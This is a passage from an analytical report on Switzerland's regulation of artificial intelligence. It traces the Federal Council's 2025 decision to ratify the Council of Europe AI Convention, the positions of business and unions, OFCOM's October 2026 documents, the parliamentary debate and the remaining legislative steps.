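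The second approach satisfies the Convention by design, but OFCOM did not show that the minimum variant would be enough. The treaty requires *effective* oversight, which a supervisor that can only investigate may not provide. The approach does not conflict with the AI Act. The EU signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, so it evidently considered the two compatible. However, Swiss law would still lack the equivalent product requirements needed to extend the MRA.

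Only the third approach includes those requirements, so it comes closest to compatibility with the AI Act in the stricter sense. It would also be the hardest to keep up to date. The EU has changed the AI Act's timetable and its treatment of machinery since the overview appeared, so a Swiss law that mirrored the 2024 text would already need revision.

OFCOM did not develop an intermediate option, in which Switzerland would ratify the Convention and adopt the EU's AI requirements only in the product laws that the MRA covers. In its analysis of the MRA, OFCOM wrote that Switzerland would have to adapt its product rules in the sectors concerned, which suggests that this option might work. The retailer would then avoid the AI Act's duties, while a manufacturer of lifts could benefit from an extended MRA. The EU would still have to agree that the Swiss rules were equivalent.

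### Signs of a preference

OFCOM made no formal recommendation, but the overview leans towards ratification. It concludes that existing rules cannot satisfactorily meet the three objectives and that the first approach would have difficulty meeting them. It mostly lists advantages for ratification, but attaches several conditions and warnings to the third approach, whose main benefit depended on negotiations with the EU. VISCHER calls the approaches "mini", "midi" and "maxi" and writes that the Federal Council chose the middle one "as expected".

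The final comparison also applies the objectives unevenly. OFCOM discusses the effect on business under the first and third approaches but not the second, although more extensive implementation could impose considerable duties on companies. It credits ratification with protecting fundamental rights but does not mention this benefit under the third approach, which also includes ratification. These omissions make the second approach look better than it would in a consistent comparison. OFCOM's deputy director had chaired the treaty negotiations, which gave the office a stake in the treaty, though this does not prove that the stake influenced the assessment.

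OFCOM showed no similar preference between minimum and more extensive implementation. That choice could matter as much as ratification to the retailer and its applicants.

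## The decision to ratify the AI Convention, and the work since

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose the second approach, which was to ratify the AI Convention, but left open how far Swiss law should go beyond the minimum. It has not yet published a bill. The first documents resulting from the decision appeared in October 2026 and deal with sectoral rules and voluntary codes.

### The four points of the decision

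The official notice, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025), is one paragraph long. It announces the ratification and the necessary changes to Swiss law, and adds that work on rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport will continue. OFCOM gave the details on its web page:

- Switzerland will incorporate the Convention into Swiss law.
- Where this requires new legislation, the changes should be specific to a sector as far as possible.
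- General rules should cover only central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection.
- Non-binding measures, such as self-declaration agreements or industry solutions, will supplement the legislation.

The Federal Council also assigned two tasks, both due by the end of 2026. The Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP) was to prepare a draft law for consultation with DETEC and the FDFA. DETEC was to draw up a plan for the non-binding measures with the FDJP, the FDFA and the economics department. These assignments fulfilled the Federal Council's November 2023 promise to issue a concrete mandate in 2025 and decide who would be responsible. The lead on legislation passed from OFCOM to the FOJ, which had written the legal analysis.

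The decision to ratify the convention closely follows the overview. The non-binding measures do too, since OFCOM had found that voluntary codes could support legislation but probably not replace it. The Federal Council's preference for sector-specific law was its own political choice. Most agencies that answered OFCOM's 2024 survey had wanted cross-sector rules, and OFCOM had listed a coordinated approach as an advantage of ratification. Support for selective changes to existing laws had come mainly from business.

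The disagreement may prove smaller than it looks. The agencies had wanted common rules mainly on transparency, data protection and discrimination, and the bill is to cover all three. Much depends on how many of these subjects the drafters treat as general. Sectoral rules might require a bank and a hospital to inform people about AI under different acts, in different words and under different supervisors, while a general rule would bind both in the same way. In February 2025 OFCOM named only data protection as an example of a general area. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) adds transparency and non-discrimination. If the bill follows that list, the exception will cover most of the bill.

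Trade with the EU received much less attention. The 2023 mandate required every approach to be compatible with the AI Act. According to OFCOM, the 2025 decision includes compatibility with the main trading partners in its instructions for the non-binding measures. Such measures may help companies follow foreign rules, but they cannot extend the MRA to AI, because that would require equivalent product rules in Swiss law. VISCHER reports that the Federal Council does not plan to adopt such rules. The bill therefore does not address the double assessment of some exported products.

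### Minimum or more extensive implementation

The four points leave open how much Switzerland will require of private companies, which is the main difference between OFCOM's two variants. The Federal Council's reluctance to write general rules suggests the minimum, but sectoral laws can also be strict.

Two weeks after the decision, VISCHER complained that the press release contained few concrete statements and wrote that the level of ambition was still unclear. The firm compared the task with the revision of the FADP, which also implemented a broadly worded Council of Europe convention. A treaty of this kind sets out principles and leaves the details to national legislators, so a Swiss retailer or insurer cannot tell from the Convention what it will have to do.

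VISCHER expected existing supervisory bodies such as FINMA and the data protection commissioner to gain powers of investigation where necessary, but no new powers to impose sanctions. This forecast matches OFCOM's minimum variant, but the Federal Council has not ruled out the more extensive one. Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence* mentions another possibility, co-regulation, in which an industry regulates itself under government oversight.

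### Business and the unions

economiesuisse welcomed the decision the same day. In its view, AI does not operate in a legal vacuum, many Swiss laws are already fit for it, and legislators should close specific gaps when problems appear instead of restricting the technology in advance. It also praised the use of industry agreements. The federation had given a further reason for this position in December 2023, in economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2023): nobody can define AI precisely in law, so rules aimed at the technology would need constant revision.

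economiesuisse's account of the overview is selective. It quotes OFCOM's remark that Switzerland's technology-neutral law offers a stable foundation, but OFCOM also concluded that existing rules could not satisfactorily meet the government's three objectives. There is a tension in the federation's position on trade as well. It wants Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's so that no new barriers arise, and it rejects a law modelled on the AI Act. That works for most software, but not for products such as lifts that face the double assessment.

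The trade union syndicom, which organises workers in media and communications, objected to the pace in *Mitwirkungsrechte der Arbeitnehmenden stärken! Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz mit Rechenschaftspflicht regulieren* (2025), a resolution drafted for its congress that June. The union expected a draft law in just under two years and new rules about two years later, around the beginning of 2029. It argued that technical progress would have made much of the overview outdated by then.

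Events have partly confirmed this, since the EU has already changed the rules that OFCOM analysed. The gaps in Swiss law change more slowly. For instance, the FADP's duty to inform people about automated decisions will not cover partly automated ones until Parliament changes it.

syndicom wanted workers to have stronger rights to information and a say when employers introduce AI, with binding effect in small and medium-sized firms too. The workforce would oversee the use of AI in companies, and a new authority would oversee its use by the state. The union also called for a ban on real-time surveillance with facial recognition. One demand went further than the AI Act, apparently by mistake. The resolution says that Switzerland, too, must not allow high-risk systems. Taken literally, the demand would outlaw the hiring software that the EU merely regulates.

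The union and VISCHER also read the FOJ's legal analysis differently. According to syndicom, the analysis recommends adopting at least the AI Act's employment rules, such as those on recruitment and emotion recognition at work. VISCHER writes that the analysis only raises the question of whether Switzerland should adopt them, and does not expect Switzerland to do so. The difference matters because ratification alone will not ban emotion recognition at work. A ban would need a separate political decision.

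### Signature and a later consultation

Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, six weeks after the decision. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the signature as reaffirming the country's commitment to using AI responsibly and in accordance with fundamental rights. A state must ratify a treaty before it is obliged to carry it out. Lara Burkhalter of BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, advises public bodies to prepare for the "ratified" Convention and to follow the consultation "in progress", although Switzerland has not ratified the treaty and the consultation has not begun.

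The FOJ is drafting the bill with OFCOM and the FDFA's Directorate of International Law. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gives the end of 2026 as the date for submitting it for consultation, and Homburger's *Swiss AI regulation tailored rules instead of a Swiss AI Act* gave clients much the same date. On 28 October 2026, however, OFCOM announced the consultation for spring 2027. The original instruction was only to prepare a draft by the end of 2026, so the FDJP could still formally meet its deadline by finishing the text in December. People outside the administration will see the draft some months later than previously indicated.

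OFCOM gave no reason for the later date. The nearest thing to an official comment on the pace came in February 2026, before the change, when the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) argued for starting with voluntary measures because they can begin sooner than legislative projects, which usually take several years.

That notice reports on a meeting of the advisory board, where members of the government discuss digital policy with invited guests from business, politics, academia and civil society. Rösti chaired the meeting. The guests discussed self-regulation in the media and energy industries, and the government says they broadly welcomed the combination of binding and non-binding measures. Their reported approval is weak evidence of wider support, since the government chose the format and wrote the summary.

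### What the bill is to cover

According to OFCOM, the bill will contain rules on five subjects. Risk assessment is new to the list, which in February 2025 named only the other four, though the Convention had always required it. Until the draft appears, the most detailed public forecast is VISCHER's from February 2025:

- **Transparency:** VISCHER expects a duty to label at least some AI-generated content. Legislators could put it in the Unfair Competition Act, but it would then not reach political disinformation. The firm also expects a register of the AI systems that public bodies use. The canton of Zurich is already working on one for "algorithmic decision-making systems", a term VISCHER prefers because "AI" is so unclear.
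- **Data protection:** VISCHER assumes that the rules on automated decisions will extend to partly automated ones, as OFCOM suggested. There could also be a duty to give reasons for such decisions.
- **Non-discrimination:** VISCHER calls this a "hot potato". A modest solution would be to make discrimination a compulsory topic in impact assessments.
- **Supervision:** Existing authorities would do the work.
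- **Risk assessment:** Public bodies would have to assess the effects of an AI project on people in advance, and some private companies might have to as well.

The proposal on discrimination shows how much discretion the drafters have. They could require a company to check whether its software disadvantages older customers and to record its findings, without giving those customers any right to sue. This would avoid rewriting private law, but it would also leave enforcement to a supervisor that VISCHER predicts could investigate but not punish.

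### The documents of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the progress so far, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Taking note, unlike approving, commits the government to nothing new. OFCOM published two documents the same day, both from the non-binding part of the work.

The first is a report on sector-specific measures for regulating AI. It draws on a survey of all federal agencies and describes current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media. OFCOM had conducted a similar survey for the overview, but most agencies were then only beginning to think about the subject. The report also helps the FOJ, which has to know which gaps the sectors are already closing before it can tell what a general act must cover, because the government wants sector-specific law wherever possible. Determining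 whether the measures are sufficient for the Convention still requires a legal assessment of each one.

The second document, which OFCOM describes as a toolkit, is a guide for associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code of conduct. It proposes a process for drawing up the commitments and contains text modules at three levels of detail, presumably so that a small firm can adopt a shorter text than a national association.

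If an association of retailers used the modules to write a code requiring members to tell job applicants when software has ranked them, applicants could benefit within months, long before any change to the FADP. But retailers outside the association would have no such duty, and an applicant whom a member failed to inform might have no remedy unless the code provided one. A code could therefore help meet the Convention's requirements on information and remedies only in combination with law.

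DETEC was to complete an implementation plan by the end of 2026. The plan is to include dialogues with individual sectors, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. Neither document is that plan, and in October OFCOM still described it as an aim and gave no date for it.

### Parliament and the Geneva summit

The bill will enter a livelier debate than the Federal Council's decision did. Just under 30 of the 246 members of Parliament have founded a group on AI, led by National Councillor Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party. According to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026), they deliberately founded it before the consultation and the international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. The group wants to bring practical knowledge of AI into Parliament before members decide on rules. The software company Salesforce and SwissAI,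 an association of AI users, support the group. Both have an interest in how Parliament regulates AI, so the group's choice of experts will deserve some attention.

Much of the autumn's argument was about international rules for the most capable AI models, which the Swiss bill may hardly touch. In July, Rösti had called in Geneva for international regulation to be as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). Opposition followed in September and October. Hurni (2026), a Social Democrat in the Council of States, warned of the dangers of too little regulation in the newspaper column *IA*. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that National Councillors from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global risks from AI.

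The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories went further in a motion asking the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from especially capable models. The government shared part of the concern but rejected the motion, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports. Parliament can still adopt it, but that would change what Switzerland argues for abroad, not the duties of a Swiss employer or hospital. The motion's main effect on the bill may be to make it harder for the government to present a minimal text as uncontroversial.

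### The steps left before ratification

Five steps remain:

1. **Consultation.** Respondents normally have at least three months to comment, so a consultation that opens in spring 2027 could still be running during the Geneva summit.
2. **Dispatch.** The Federal Council revises the draft and sends it to Parliament with an explanatory report, known as a dispatch. This is where the estimate of costs missing from the overview should appear.
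3. **Parliament.** Both chambers have to approve the treaty and agree on the same text of the implementing law. Switzerland elects a new Parliament in October 2027, and the bill will probably reach that one.
4. **Possible referendum.** Opponents have 100 days to collect the necessary signatures. Treaties that require new federal laws are open to a referendum as well, and Parliament can combine the treaty and the laws in a single vote. If voters reject the treaty, the Federal Council cannot ratify it.
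5. **Ratification.** The Federal Council deposits a formal document with the Council of Europe.

The Convention takes effect internationally about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. For a state that joins later, it takes effect about three months after that state ratifies it.

The revision of the FADP took almost seven years. The government opened the consultation in December 2016, Parliament passed the law in September 2020, and it took effect in September 2023. At the same speed, an AI law that went out for consultation in spring 2027 would apply from around the end of 2033. The AI bill could well move faster, since the FADP revision was a complete overhaul, but syndicom's estimate of two years from draft to new rules looks optimistic.

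Switzerland must settle the question the Federal Council left open in February 2025 by the time it ratifies the Convention. It must make its declaration on the private sector then, if it did not do so on signing.
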